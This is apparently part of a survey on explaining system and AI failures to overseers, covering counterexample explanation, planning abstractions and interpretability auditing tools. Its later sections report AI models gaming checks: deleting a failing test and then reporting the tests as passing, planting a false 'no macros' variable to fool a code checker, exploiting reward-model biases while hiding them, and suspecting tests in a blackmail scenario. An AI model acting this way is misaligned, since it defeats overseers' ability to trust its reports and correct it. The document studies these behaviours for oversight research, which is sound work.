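Templates can generate far more sentences than anyone wants to read, so a tool has to choose among them. *Counterexamples for Robotic Planning Explained in Structured Language* (Feng, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2018) treats this choice as an optimisation problem. Its example is a robot in a warehouse, which the paper models as a Markov decision process. In each state the robot chooses an action, and chance determines where it ends up. For instance, a robot that tries to go east from the charging station succeeds with probability 0.9 and ends up one cell south with probability 0.1.

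The robot's probability of entering an area reserved for humans must not exceed 0.3. A single run in which the robot enters the area does not violate this requirement, so the counterexample has to be a part of the model, with a choice of action in each state, in which the probability of entering the area exceeds 0.3.

Every sentence has the form "The robot [action] when [condition]". Feng and colleagues define three properties of a set of such sentences:

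- It is **sound** if each sentence describes what the robot does in at least one state of the counterexample.
- It is **complete** if exactly one sentence describes the robot's action in each state of the counterexample.
- It is **minimal** if no smaller set would do.

They compute the counterexample and its sentences together using mixed-integer linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best combination of numbers and yes-or-no choices under linear constraints. Write p(s) for the probability of reaching the human zone from state s within the counterexample, and λ for the permitted limit. Let θ(s,a) be 1 if the robot takes action a in state s, and let μ(a,c) be 1 if the explanation includes the sentence "The robot does a when c". The program minimises Σ μ(a,c), the number of sentences, subject to:

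1. p(start) > λ
2. p(s) = 1 if s is in the human zone
3. p(s) ≤ (1 − θ(s,a)) + Σ P(s,a,s′) × p(s′), summing over the states s′ that can follow
4. p(s) ≤ Σ θ(s,a), summing over actions
5. θ(s,a) ≤ Σ μ(a,c), summing over conditions c that hold in s

The first constraint ensures that the result breaks the requirement. The third prevents the program from overstating the danger. If the robot takes action a, p(s) cannot exceed the risk that follows from a. If it doesn't take a, the constraint has no effect. The fourth lets a state contribute to the risk only if the robot acts there, and the fifth requires a sentence for every action taken.

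In a nine-cell warehouse, the counterexample has six states. Describing each separately takes six sentences, but the program needs only four:

- The robot moves south when north of the pick-up area.
- The robot moves east when west of the pick-up area.
- The robot moves north when in the pick-up area.
- The robot stops when in the human zone.

The first sentence covers three states, because the robot moves south in all of them and all are north of the pick-up area.

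These sentences are easy to read, but they leave out how the robot gets into the human zone. That zone is immediately east of the pick-up area, and none of the sentences describes the robot moving east from there. The robot apparently goes back and forth between the pick-up area and the cell to the north until a move goes wrong and takes it east. An engineer can work this out from the map, but the template has no way to express a move that goes wrong. The set therefore omits the event that the requirement is about, even though it is minimal, sound and complete by the definitions above.

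A sentence can also be "sound" without holding in every case it seems to cover. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that "The robot moves south when north of the pick-up area" may be false for some cells north of the pick-up area, but a reader would naturally take it as a general rule. The sentence about the lift could be misread in the same way if someone drops the word "can".

A counterexample with fewer sentences doesn't necessarily have fewer states. On a 20-by-20 map, the new method's counterexample had three sentences and 39 states, while an older method that minimises states found one with 19. On a 50-by-50 map, the new method took 32 seconds and again needed only three sentences, while the older method exceeded its one-hour limit on every map of 30 by 30 or larger. The paper reports no test of whether people understood the sentences.

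### Do engineers understand the explanations?

Of the 116 publications Kaleeswaran and colleagues reviewed, 97 evaluate their method in some way, but only 6 include a user study. Researchers more often measured running time or worked through an example. In one of the six, 17 developers spent less time analysing a shortened counterexample than the original.

The review recommends traces and tables for experts in both formal methods and the system, familiar engineering diagrams for domain experts who know a little about formal methods, and text for domain experts who know nothing about them. This advice is sensible, but it rests mainly on judgement because few studies have tested it.

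The same team later ran a study at the engineering company Bosch, where two of its members had worked on explaining counterexamples. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, first surveyed 41 automotive engineers. Thirty said that identifying inconsistent formal specifications was at least slightly hard. Eighteen found formal notation hard to understand and 14 found it easy. The 18 included five of the 11 self-rated experts, so experience helped less than one might expect. One safety engineer said that with temporal formulas "you just think you understood correctly".

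Thirteen engineers with some knowledge of formal methods then took a before-and-after test. They first studied a checker's raw output for a simple airbag system. Within fifteen days, they watched a video about the team's explanation tool and used its output to study an electronic power steering system. The tool, which works with contracts, lists the conflicting guarantees and their components, highlights the faulty states and variables, and gives the value a variable should have had.

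| Result, out of 13 engineers | Raw output, airbag | Explanation, steering |
|---|---|---|
| Said they understood the result | 6 | 12 |
| Found both inconsistent components | 8 | 10 |
| Found all the inconsistent specifications | 4 | 9 |
| Gave the correct reason | 4 | 11 |
| Gave a correct repair | 4 | 9 |

The last two rows are probably the best evidence in the study, because engineers had to give a reason and a repair, which takes more than copying the explanation. These rows count only engineers who had found at least some of the inconsistent specifications. The first row is self-reported, and people can feel that they understand a clear explanation without being able to use it. The third row partly tests reading, because the explanation names the inconsistent guarantees.

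The study's design is still weak. There was no control group, so practice could explain part of the improvement, and the engineers saw a different system each time. The researchers were also testing their own tool, mostly on colleagues. But two of their choices worked against the tool. The steering system was the harder of the two systems, and they had highlighted the inconsistent specifications in the raw output, which a checker would not have done. The study makes it fairly likely that explanations of this kind help, but it can't show by how much.

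Even with the explanation, four engineers failed to give a correct repair, and 11 of the 13 thought a list of possible repairs would be at least probably helpful. Although the engineers praised the tool, only four of the nine who gave an opinion leaned towards using it in their own project. Those who were reluctant usually said it didn't fit their existing processes and software. Overseers may be similarly reluctant to use an explanation that arrives outside the system where they make their decisions.

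### Counterexamples for a machine reader

The reader of a counterexample can now be a language model. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, compared kinds of feedback on 65 questions about a dialysis machine. Each question described the machine's condition and asked how the machine must respond. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered, and a solver (a program that determines whether logical statements can all be true together) checked each answer against the machine's 64 safety requirements.

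The solver checks the model's answer by looking for a counterexample, a concrete state of the machine in which the requirements and the described condition hold but the answer is false. If such a state exists, the requirements do not imply the answer, and the solver outputs that state. The model then had up to five attempts to repair its answer.

| Feedback after a rejected answer | Correct at first | Correct after repairs |
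|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 55.4% |
| A generic rejection | 53.8% | 58.5% |
| The violated requirement | 46.2% | 80.0% |
| The violated requirement and a counterexample | 46.2% | 98.5% |

Telling the model only that it was wrong barely helped. Telling it which rule it had broken helped a lot, and adding a concrete counterexample brought it to 64 correct answers out of 65. This is a good argument for reporting both the broken rule and a counterexample. But the experiment didn't test the counterexample alone, so it can't show whether the model also needed the rule.

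It is also unclear how far the result applies to people. One of the main reasons to explain counterexamples is that people get bored reading long lists of values, and language models don't have this problem. The same solver also gave the feedback and graded the answers, so a model that adjusts its answer until the solver finds no more counterexamples will score well whether or not it has understood the requirement.

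Current tools combine visual displays for people with repairs proposed by language models. *Model Visualization, Digest and Repair* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents ModelWisdom, a tool for TLA+, a language for specifying systems. It colours each state that violates a required property and links the state to that property. An engineer can click on a step to see the line of the specification behind it, and can fold away parts of the diagram. A language model summarises the specification in English and proposes repairs, which the checker can test in repeated rounds.

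In the demonstration, the researchers changed a rule for removing beans from a can so that it subtracted one white bean instead of two. ModelWisdom found the violation and corrected the rule to subtract two. The demonstration covers every step from a coloured state to a corrected line, but only for a small fault whose fix the researchers already knew. They report no user evaluation.

### What carries over to neural networks

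Most of these techniques start from a complete requirement and a model whose variables mean something to an engineer. A neural network usually lacks both. Nobody has written a formula that defines a helpful answer, for example, and although the numbers inside a network describe it completely, they aren't labelled with concepts such as "door".

Even carefully written requirements can be ambiguous. When Hall and Eiers had a language model translate each of the 64 dialysis requirements into logic five times, the translations of 12 requirements differed in meaning. Two rules, for flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres a minute, left it unclear which applied at exactly 200. The solver exposed such disagreements by producing a case where the translations gave different results. Overseers could use a similar method without formal logic by asking the people who wrote a policy to rule on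 a few borderline cases before anyone tests an AI system against it.

The methods carry over better to an AI agent's actions than to its internal workings. For example, a shop can require that its agent never issue a refund above $200 without approval. The agent's log, like the lift's table, has columns, here for the amount, the approval and the payment, and a program can find violations in it. An engineer can then cut the log down to the relevant steps, mark the missing approval and explain the violation in a sentence that a shift supervisor will understand.

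Comparing the failure with a similar successful run also works, if the engineer can run the system again. The researchers who changed "vodka" to "champagne" in the Russian-reply case were looking for such a run, and learned something from not finding one. But a language model may give different answers to the same prompt, so one success after a change is weak evidence that the change caused it. The engineer needs repeated runs with and without the change, which makes the failure more like the warehouse robot's than the lift's.

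Model checking's guarantees mostly don't carry over to testing with prompts. A model checker that completes its search without finding a counterexample has proved something about its model of the system, but ten thousand prompts without a failure don't rule out a failure on the next one. An engineer who shortens a failing prompt usually can't know that no shorter prompt fails, or that the nearest successful prompt they found is the nearest that exists. The search also doesn't normally lead to a contract or a line of code. The lift's engineer can add a check that the door has closed and run the model checker again, whereas an engineer who retrains a network has to go back to testing.

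## Can the right level of detail be computed?

A program can compute how much detail a person needs if it has an explicit model of the task and a record of what the person expected to happen. Researchers in AI planning, the study of how to find sequences of actions that reach a goal, have developed methods that start from a person's mistaken expectation and search for the smallest addition to the person's knowledge that would correct it. Tools that shorten counterexamples mostly don't account for what the reader already knows.

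### The abstraction lattice

A planning model describes a task using actions and true-or-false facts, such as "the battery is above 75%". Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

Deleting a fact from the starting state, the goal and every action gives a coarser model of the same task. Every plan that works in the full model also works in the coarser one. Some plans that fail in the full model work there too, because the actions have fewer preconditions. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, arrange these models in an abstraction lattice, with the full model at the bottom and one more fact removed at each step up. If there are five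 facts that someone might not know, the lattice has up to 32 models.

The method assumes that each person's understanding of the task matches one of these models. A layperson's model is near the top, and the lead designer's is near the bottom.

### Why does the rover go back to the lander?

A foil is an alternative plan that the person expected to work. *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) gives the example of a Mars rover that has to sample a rock. The rover plans to drive to the lander, recharge, drive to the rock and take the sample. The foil is to drive straight to the rock, which an operator who knows nothing about the battery would expect to work.

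Sampling requires a battery level above 75%, and the rover starts below that. The foil works only in models that leave out this threshold, so the explanation gives the threshold, the rover's lower charge, and the solution, which is to recharge at the lander. It omits four other facts the operator might not know: two lower battery thresholds, whether the storage is full, and whether the solar panels are active.

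An engineer might instead ask why the rover doesn't drive to the rock, charge from its solar cells and then take the sample. Telling the engineer about the threshold would be useless, because this foil already allows for it. The engineer needs to know that the foil fails because the solar panels aren't active.

The program can work without being told which facts the person is missing. Since the person believed the foil would work, their model must be one in which it does. The program takes the coarsest such models and searches for facts that make the foil fail in them. Adding detail to a model can only rule plans out, so the same facts also make the foil fail in every more detailed model. The explanation also shouldn't repeat what a better-informed reader knows, because anyone who knew about the 75% threshold would not have proposed the foil. But this assumes people apply everything they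 know, and a tired operator could know the threshold and forget it.

If the person proposes several foils, the program looks for the cheapest set of facts that refutes all of them, where cost is the number of changes to the person's model. This problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. A faster, approximate method repeatedly adds the fact with the lowest cost per foil refuted. Sreedharan and colleagues compared the two on 30 rover problems:

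| Method, with four foils | Average changes to explain | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 10.9 | 204 seconds |
| Approximate search | 11.4 | 49 seconds |
| Explain every fact the person might be missing | 192.8 | – |

The explanation that needs the fewest changes is not necessarily the easiest to understand, because counting changes doesn't measure how familiar the ideas are. The 2021 version lets a designer weight the changes so that the program tries simple facts before technical ones. In a 2018 demonstration, a kitchen robot asks for help with putting a jar of sugar on a high shelf. A lay person who asks why learns that the robot can't reach the shelf. An expert who suggests a particular grip learns that holding the jar near its base would make the robot hit the table.

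### Does less detail help people?

The 2018 method assumes that people's knowledge is incomplete but never wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues relax this assumption in the 2021 paper. A person with false beliefs may propose a foil for reasons other than missing facts, so the foil no longer shows what they know. The program can still find facts that refute the foil, but it must consider every fact in the model, since the person could be wrong about any of them.

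The 2021 paper also tests whether less detailed explanations are easier to use. Twenty-eight students played a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. The students didn't know that they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. Whenever they tried an impossible move, half of them saw an explanation with the full state of the game and all its rules, and the other half saw only the part about a precondition they had failed to meet.

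| Average result | Full detail | Reduced detail |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 200.9 seconds | 163.5 seconds |
| Self-rated workload, on a 20-point scale | 10.1 | 8.4 |

The paper reports only averages, and with 14 people in each group the differences could be due to chance. The researchers also chose the level of detail by picking a failed precondition at random rather than by running their search. The study is therefore weak evidence that less detail helps, and it doesn't test the method for choosing the level. It doesn't contradict Vicente's finding that people diagnosed faults better with a fuller display, because that display added the principles connecting the parts of the plant, whereas the extra detail in Sokoban was mostly irrelevant.

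### Explaining why a task is impossible

Sometimes an overseer wants to know why a system didn't do a task at all. In *Why Couldn't You do that?*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) give the example of a woman who asks for one taxi for herself and three friends. The booking system replies that this is impossible and suggests two taxis. She has no particular plan in mind but believes that some plan would work.

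The program constructs its explanation in three steps:

1. It finds the coarsest model in which the task is still impossible.
2. It moves to a slightly coarser model, in which the task is possible, and lists the subgoals that every successful plan must reach, in order.
3. It returns to the first model and finds the earliest subgoal that is out of reach there.

A new city rule limits taxis to two passengers. Any plan for four passengers must at some point have three in the car, so every plan fails there. The same method works if a person only restricts the plan, for instance by ruling out a route, which is closer to how people ask questions than giving a complete alternative plan.

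In two studies, online workers read a conversation about delivering a package and chose the explanation they preferred. In the first, 95% of 39 people chose an explanation that named the unreachable subgoal, with or without an example, over a list of three failed plans. In the second, about 75% of 60 people chose an explanation that named the subgoal over one example of a failed plan alone, and about 44% wanted both the subgoal and the example. The studies did not measure how well people understood the explanations.

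*Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2025) extends the idea to other kinds of simplification. A simplification is allowed only if the answer to the user's question stays the same. In the paper's example, a robot chef can't bake a cake because it has no whisk and can't make the batter. The full problem also includes the geometry of the robot's arm and the chance that something slips from its grip. Baking would be impossible even without these complications, so the program can leave them out and show the user an attempt that fails at the mixing step.

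### When system and person share no vocabulary

These methods need facts with names that people understand. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that the internal representations of systems that learn from data may not translate directly into human vocabulary. For example, a program may represent the state of the video game Montezuma's Revenge as 256 bytes of memory, which aren't labelled with the names of objects in the game, such as "skull".

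In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) ask people for the concepts they use, such as "a skull is on the left" or "holding the key". For each concept, they train a classifier, a small program that detects from the internal state whether the concept applies. Suppose someone asks why the player jumped over a skull instead of walking left. The explanation program tries walking left in the game and finds that it fails. It then lists every concept that is absent at that moment, including negative ones such as "no skull on the left", since any could be the missing precondition.

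Next, the program samples nearby states in which walking left does work. If the player can walk left without the key, the key can't be a precondition, so the program removes it from the list. Whatever remains after many samples is a candidate explanation, in this case that walking left failed because there was a skull on the left. If nothing remains, the person's concepts can't explain the failure, and someone has to supply new ones or combine existing ones.

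A concept can also stay on the list by luck, particularly if it is nearly always present. The program therefore estimates the probability that each concept really is a precondition. Write q for the probability before any samples and f for the fraction of all states in which the concept is present. If the classifier is perfect and the concept is present in n independently sampled states where the action works, the probability becomes

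q / (q + (1 − q) × fⁿ)

If q is 50% and n is 3, the probability rises to 99.9% for a concept present in 10% of states, but only to 51% for one present in 99% of states, because that concept would probably have been there anyway. The full method also accounts for classifier errors.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on four foils in Montezuma's Revenge and on variants of Sokoban, and it found the correct explanation every time. The lowest probability it gave to a correct explanation was about 51%, for a very common concept. The researchers supplied the concepts for Montezuma's Revenge themselves, but graduate students unfamiliar with the research supplied those for Sokoban, which makes Sokoban the fairer test.

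In a separate study, students played the Sokoban variant with the hidden switch. Those who saw the missing precondition after a failed move finished in 44 seconds on average, while those who saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that matter most to an AI player, took 134 seconds. The difference was statistically significant, but the comparison favored the first group because naming the missing precondition practically tells players what to do. The result still suggests that showing people where to look helps them much less than telling them what is wrong.

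An empty list reliably shows that the vocabulary is missing something only if the classifiers are accurate, and a non-empty list can still mislead. If the person's vocabulary has no name for the true cause, a concept that always accompanies it may remain on the list instead. Suppose a shop's AI agent issues improper refunds because it reads an expired returns policy, and it reads that policy only when an order is old. A manager whose vocabulary covers orders but not the agent's documents might learn that the agent fails "because the order is old". That explanation would be good enough for deciding to send old orders to a person, but an engineer who relied on it would look for the fault in the wrong place. The probability formula doesn't solve this problem, because the experiments treated concepts as independent of one another.

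### Failures that exist only in a coarse model

A coarse model can also show a failure that the real system can't produce. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The light is required to always return to red eventually. To save work, an engineer merges green and yellow into one state, "go". The real light can move from green to yellow, so in the coarse model "go" can follow "go". A model checker then finds a run in which the light changes from red to "go" and stays there forever. This is a spurious counterexample, because the real light always turns red after yellow.

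Engineers put up with spurious counterexamples because detailed models are often too large to check. The method handles requirements about what must hold on every run. Because the coarse model includes everything the real design can do, any such requirement that holds for the coarse model also holds for the design. If the checker finds a counterexample, the method replays it step by step on the detailed model. If the replay succeeds, the failure is real. If not, the counterexample is spurious, and the method adds detail to the coarse model at the point where the replay failed, then checks again.

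In one example, the coarse model merges a program's 12 states into four groups of three. The checker finds a run through all four groups. The replay on the actual program begins with states 1, 2 and 3, continues to 4, 5 and 6, and then reaches only state 9, which doesn't lead to the fourth group. State 7, in the same group as state 9, does lead there, but the replay never reaches it. Merging states 7 and 9 gave the coarse model a route that the program doesn't have, so the method separates them and leaves the other groups alone.

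Finding the smallest refinement is computationally hard in general, so the method uses a reasonably small one. On a Fujitsu processor design with about 10,000 lines of code, two other model checkers failed to finish. The new method started from a model that left out 144 variables, refined it three times and found a previously unknown bug.

A foil is much like a spurious counterexample, since each is a run that works in a coarse model but not in the detailed one. In Clarke and colleagues' method, however, the coarse model is already known, whereas an explanation program has to infer the person's model from the foil.

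A report's summary of an AI failure is a coarse model, so someone should reproduce the failure on the actual system before an overseer acts on the summary. Suppose a tester reports that a shop's AI agent refunds anyone who complains twice. This implies that a customer who complains twice about a $900 television will get their money back. An engineer tries it and finds that the agent requests the refund but the payment system blocks it, because refunds above $200 need approval. The report should then mention the approval limit, because that is why the prediction was wrong, but it doesn't need more detail about the agent's prompts or training.

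A language model's behaviour varies between runs, so the engineer should replay the failure several times before calling it spurious. Unlike the coarse model of the traffic light, a tester's summary isn't guaranteed to cover everything the agent can do. Replaying failures can therefore expose false alarms, but it can't reveal failures that the summary leaves out.

### What the methods need

All these methods need some kind of task model. For the game experiments, a simulator was enough, but the program still had to detect when an action had failed. An AI agent built on a language model usually works within explicit rules, such as spending limits and access permissions, and engineers can write these as preconditions. A lattice built from them could explain why the payment system blocked a refund, but not why the language model requested it, because the rules only limit what the agent can do.

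The methods also require a foil or at least an expectation, and an overseer who faces an unfamiliar failure may not have one. One way around this is to compare agents with each other. *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction* (2022) groups states so that the differences between several agents stand out, with a penalty for using more groups. An engineer could use this to compare an agent before and after an update. However, someone still has to set the size of the penalty, which helps determine the level of detail.

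Explaining only a difference isn't always best, either. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) compared complete descriptions of an agent's behaviour with descriptions of how it differs from behaviour the reader already knows. The complete descriptions generally worked better when they were the same length or shorter. If an agent's whole refund rule fits into two sentences, a supervisor should probably be given the whole rule.

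The most serious limitation for overseers is that these methods are designed for cases in which the system is right and the person is mistaken. When an AI system fails, the person is often right. A supervisor who asks why the agent didn't request approval before issuing a refund may have proposed a plan that would have worked. No added fact can refute that foil, because it works even in the full model. The search then ends without an explanation, but this is still useful because it shows that nothing in the modelled task prevented the agent from doing what the supervisor expected. To find out why the agent acted differently, an engineer has to look at its instructions, its training or the AI model itself.

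## What can an explanation in the model's internal terms reveal?

An engineer who looks inside an AI model for the cause of a failure depends on the tool that turns the model's activations into concepts, and on how well someone has checked the tool's output.

### Feature dictionaries and attribution graphs

Much of this work starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation by adding up a few of them. These directions are called features, as in "a feature tied to Russia became active". Training rewards the network only for rebuilding activations accurately from a few directions, but many of the directions match concepts that people recognise.

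Someone then has to name each feature, usually by looking at the passages where it is most active. Šekrst and Geld point out that a name can predict when a feature will be active even if it describes only something that tends to accompany the feature.

An attribution graph estimates how much each feature contributed to other features and to the model's output. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path through a feature for Texas to the answer, "Austin". To test this, they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the graph had been wrong about the feature's role, the swap would probably have failed. But the features belong to a substitute network that imitates the original, and each graph takes a lot of human work, so nobody can make one for every strange answer.

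### How a natural language autoencoder works

Natural language autoencoders need no dictionary. Anthropic published the method in May 2026, having already used it on the language-switching failure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build each autoencoder from two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from those passages alone.

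Write h for the original activation and ĥ for the reconstructor's version. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between them:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's tools score between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text eliminates 60% to 80% of the error from guessing the average. The score doesn't measure what share of the statements in the text are true.

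The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Untrained copies of the model wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read each passage. This step alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. In the main stage of training, they rewarded the verbaliser for text that led to a good reconstruction and penalised it for drifting far from the style of the summaries. In early experiments without the summaries, the text sometimes became garbled while the score kept rising.

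Šekrst and Geld illustrate the problem with a description of an activation that occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". Suppose the verbaliser adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from the mention of apologetic words alone. In that case the remark about bad news doesn't raise the score, and a false remark that the model is estimating the reader's social class might not lower it. A false statement can even raise the score if it leads the reconstructor towards the right activation.

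### The tool that returned 492

In pre-release testing of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output when it was wrong or surprising. In one test, a user asked the model to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the tool's result, despite instructions to report results accurately.

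Anyone who reads the transcript can say that the model hid a discrepancy. This describes the effect fairly but suggests dishonesty, and the transcript can't show whether the model was being dishonest. The verbaliser's text suggested another explanation, that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and went back to this cached answer afterwards.

The text also contained references to deception and to something being incorrect. An investigator who searched the whole transcript for such words could easily have reported that the model was lying. But these references appeared only at the token (a word or part of a word) where the model gave its answer. A model that had planned to deceive would presumably have represented the deception earlier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model was registering the mismatch as it answered, and had not planned to conceal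 it.

The researchers used an attribution graph to check the cached-answer explanation. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was reading the problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both the cached answer and the tool's output contributed to the final answer, but the cached answer had more influence.

The graph is good evidence of where the answer came from. But the case against planned deception rests mostly on the absence of earlier text about it, and the verbaliser can miss things. In another of Anthropic's tests, the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the verbaliser's text for the neighbouring tokens didn't mention suspicion.

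The two explanations suggest different repairs. An engineer who reads that the model hid a discrepancy might train it to be more honest in general. An engineer who reads that a cached answer outweighed the tool's might train the model to compare the two answers and report any conflict, which seems more likely to work. A deployment lead can act without knowing which explanation is right, because the model's account of a tool result is unreliable either way and the system should record the tool's output directly. The model's answer was correct in this test, but if the tool had been right and the model wrong, the user could have received a wrong number that appeared to come from a calculation.

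### Graders and tests that the model didn't mention

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, describes two cases from training in which the model broke an instruction and the verbaliser's text referred to a grader. In the first, the model was told to complete a task without macros but used them anyway, and put an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True", at the top of its script. The model never mentioned grading, but the verbaliser's text described the variable as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

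In the second case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported that the five tests passed and didn't mention the deletion. The verbaliser produced text about a grader at roughly 10% of the tokens.

An overseer could have caught both breaches from the transcripts, since the variable is plainly false and the deletion is recorded. The internal evidence adds a possible motive, but this is less certain. Anthropic didn't test whether the apparent reasoning about a grader affected what the model did. In the deletion case, a feature related to knowingly breaking rules became active, but the researchers found no feature for awareness of a grader. They suspected that their feature dictionary was too small, and still trusted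 the verbaliser because its output mentioned the grader at so many tokens. They may be right, but the prompt included the fact that most of the model's reward came from passing the tests, so some of the text about grading could reflect the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did test for an effect in a simpler setting. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, followed by a user's request for an odd one. The model almost always replied with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the verbaliser's text and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Write Δ for the difference between the two resulting activations. They changed the model's real activation h to

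h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the push. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a push in a random direction.

This shows that the state described in the text influences the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld object that it doesn't show what the state is. A belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions and a leaning towards one kind of answer could all respond in the same way. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers apparently could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

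It matters more to a safety committee when a model suspects a test without saying so, because it may then behave better than it would in use. In one Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. In one run, it didn't blackmail him and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the verbaliser's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

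To measure how common this was, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if the verbaliser's text for any of them referred to a test. False alarms are likely under this rule because one token is enough to flag a transcript. If the verbaliser wrongly mentioned a test for one token in 1,000, and the errors were independent, the rule would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. On real coding sessions inside Anthropic it flagged 2 of 50, both about designing evaluations. The share of transcripts counted as test-aware exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. According to Anthropic's summary, the figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% in ordinary use.

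The researchers couldn't check the model's beliefs directly, so they tested whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards test awareness and fell when they pushed the other way. When they made the prompts more realistic, it fell or stayed the same. These checks are sensible, but Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing only how artificial a prompt looked would also pass them. The percentages are also unreliable. On the blackmail test, the measure showed less awareness than the model openly expressed.

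Such findings can change how a safety committee interprets a good result. In another test, Claude Mythos Preview played an assistant at a credit union, and a simulated user hinted at suicidal thoughts while adding a beneficiary to an account. The model gently suggested crisis services and never mentioned a test, but the verbaliser's text described the situation as "an AI safety test scenario". A committee should therefore be more cautious about treating that reply as evidence of how the model would treat a real customer. But the evidence that the model suspected a test is also limited. Anthropic's second detection method agreed only weakly with the verbaliser overall, and the system card's examples are ones that both methods flagged.

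### Do internal tools help investigators find hidden behaviour?

One way to test a tool is to give an investigator a model with a known hidden flaw. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, such as by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

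The investigator was Claude Sonnet 4.6, given various tools. To succeed, it had to discover that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

This is an improvement, but the investigator still failed in at least 85% of its attempts. The autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the investigator found. It mainly helped connect a behaviour, such as the chocolate, to the idea of exploiting a reward model. When the investigator could search just the early training documents, including the invented ones, search worked well on its own and the autoencoder added nothing.

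The researchers also knew from earlier work which part of the network to examine, whereas investigators auditing a new model wouldn't. The choice mattered because autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a broader test, gives less encouraging results. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour to some versions through documents describing it and to others through example conversations. They then trained every version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

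The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could question each model and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It counted as successful if any guess was right. With chat alone it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools didn't use the model's internals at all. They had a second language model write a wide variety of prompts, and they raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The benefit of internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

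| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 percentage points |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The internal tools included feature dictionaries and an earlier kind of activation-to-text tool, but not natural language autoencoders, which came out three months later. A feature dictionary clearly helped in one case, where a model was hiding its scepticism about AI regulation. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 with a dictionary that showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. But two of the tools that generated varied prompts raised the number to 15.

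Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool surfaces and what an investigator does with it the tool-to-agent gap. Part of the gap came from investigators not using their tools. One tool went unused in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Tools also distracted investigators. For example, one adjusted the model's activations to make it more honest, but this often produced confessions to faults the model didn't have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

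Even relevant evidence didn't always lead to the right guess. When one model couldn't solve a programming problem, it wrote code that returned the answers needed to pass the tests. A good clue in the feature dictionary was a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But investigators responded to it by asking generic questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour. An overseer who received the same feature name in a report would probably do no better. The explanation "It fakes solutions to pass the tests" is much more useful, but somebody has to work it out from the clue and then confirm it.

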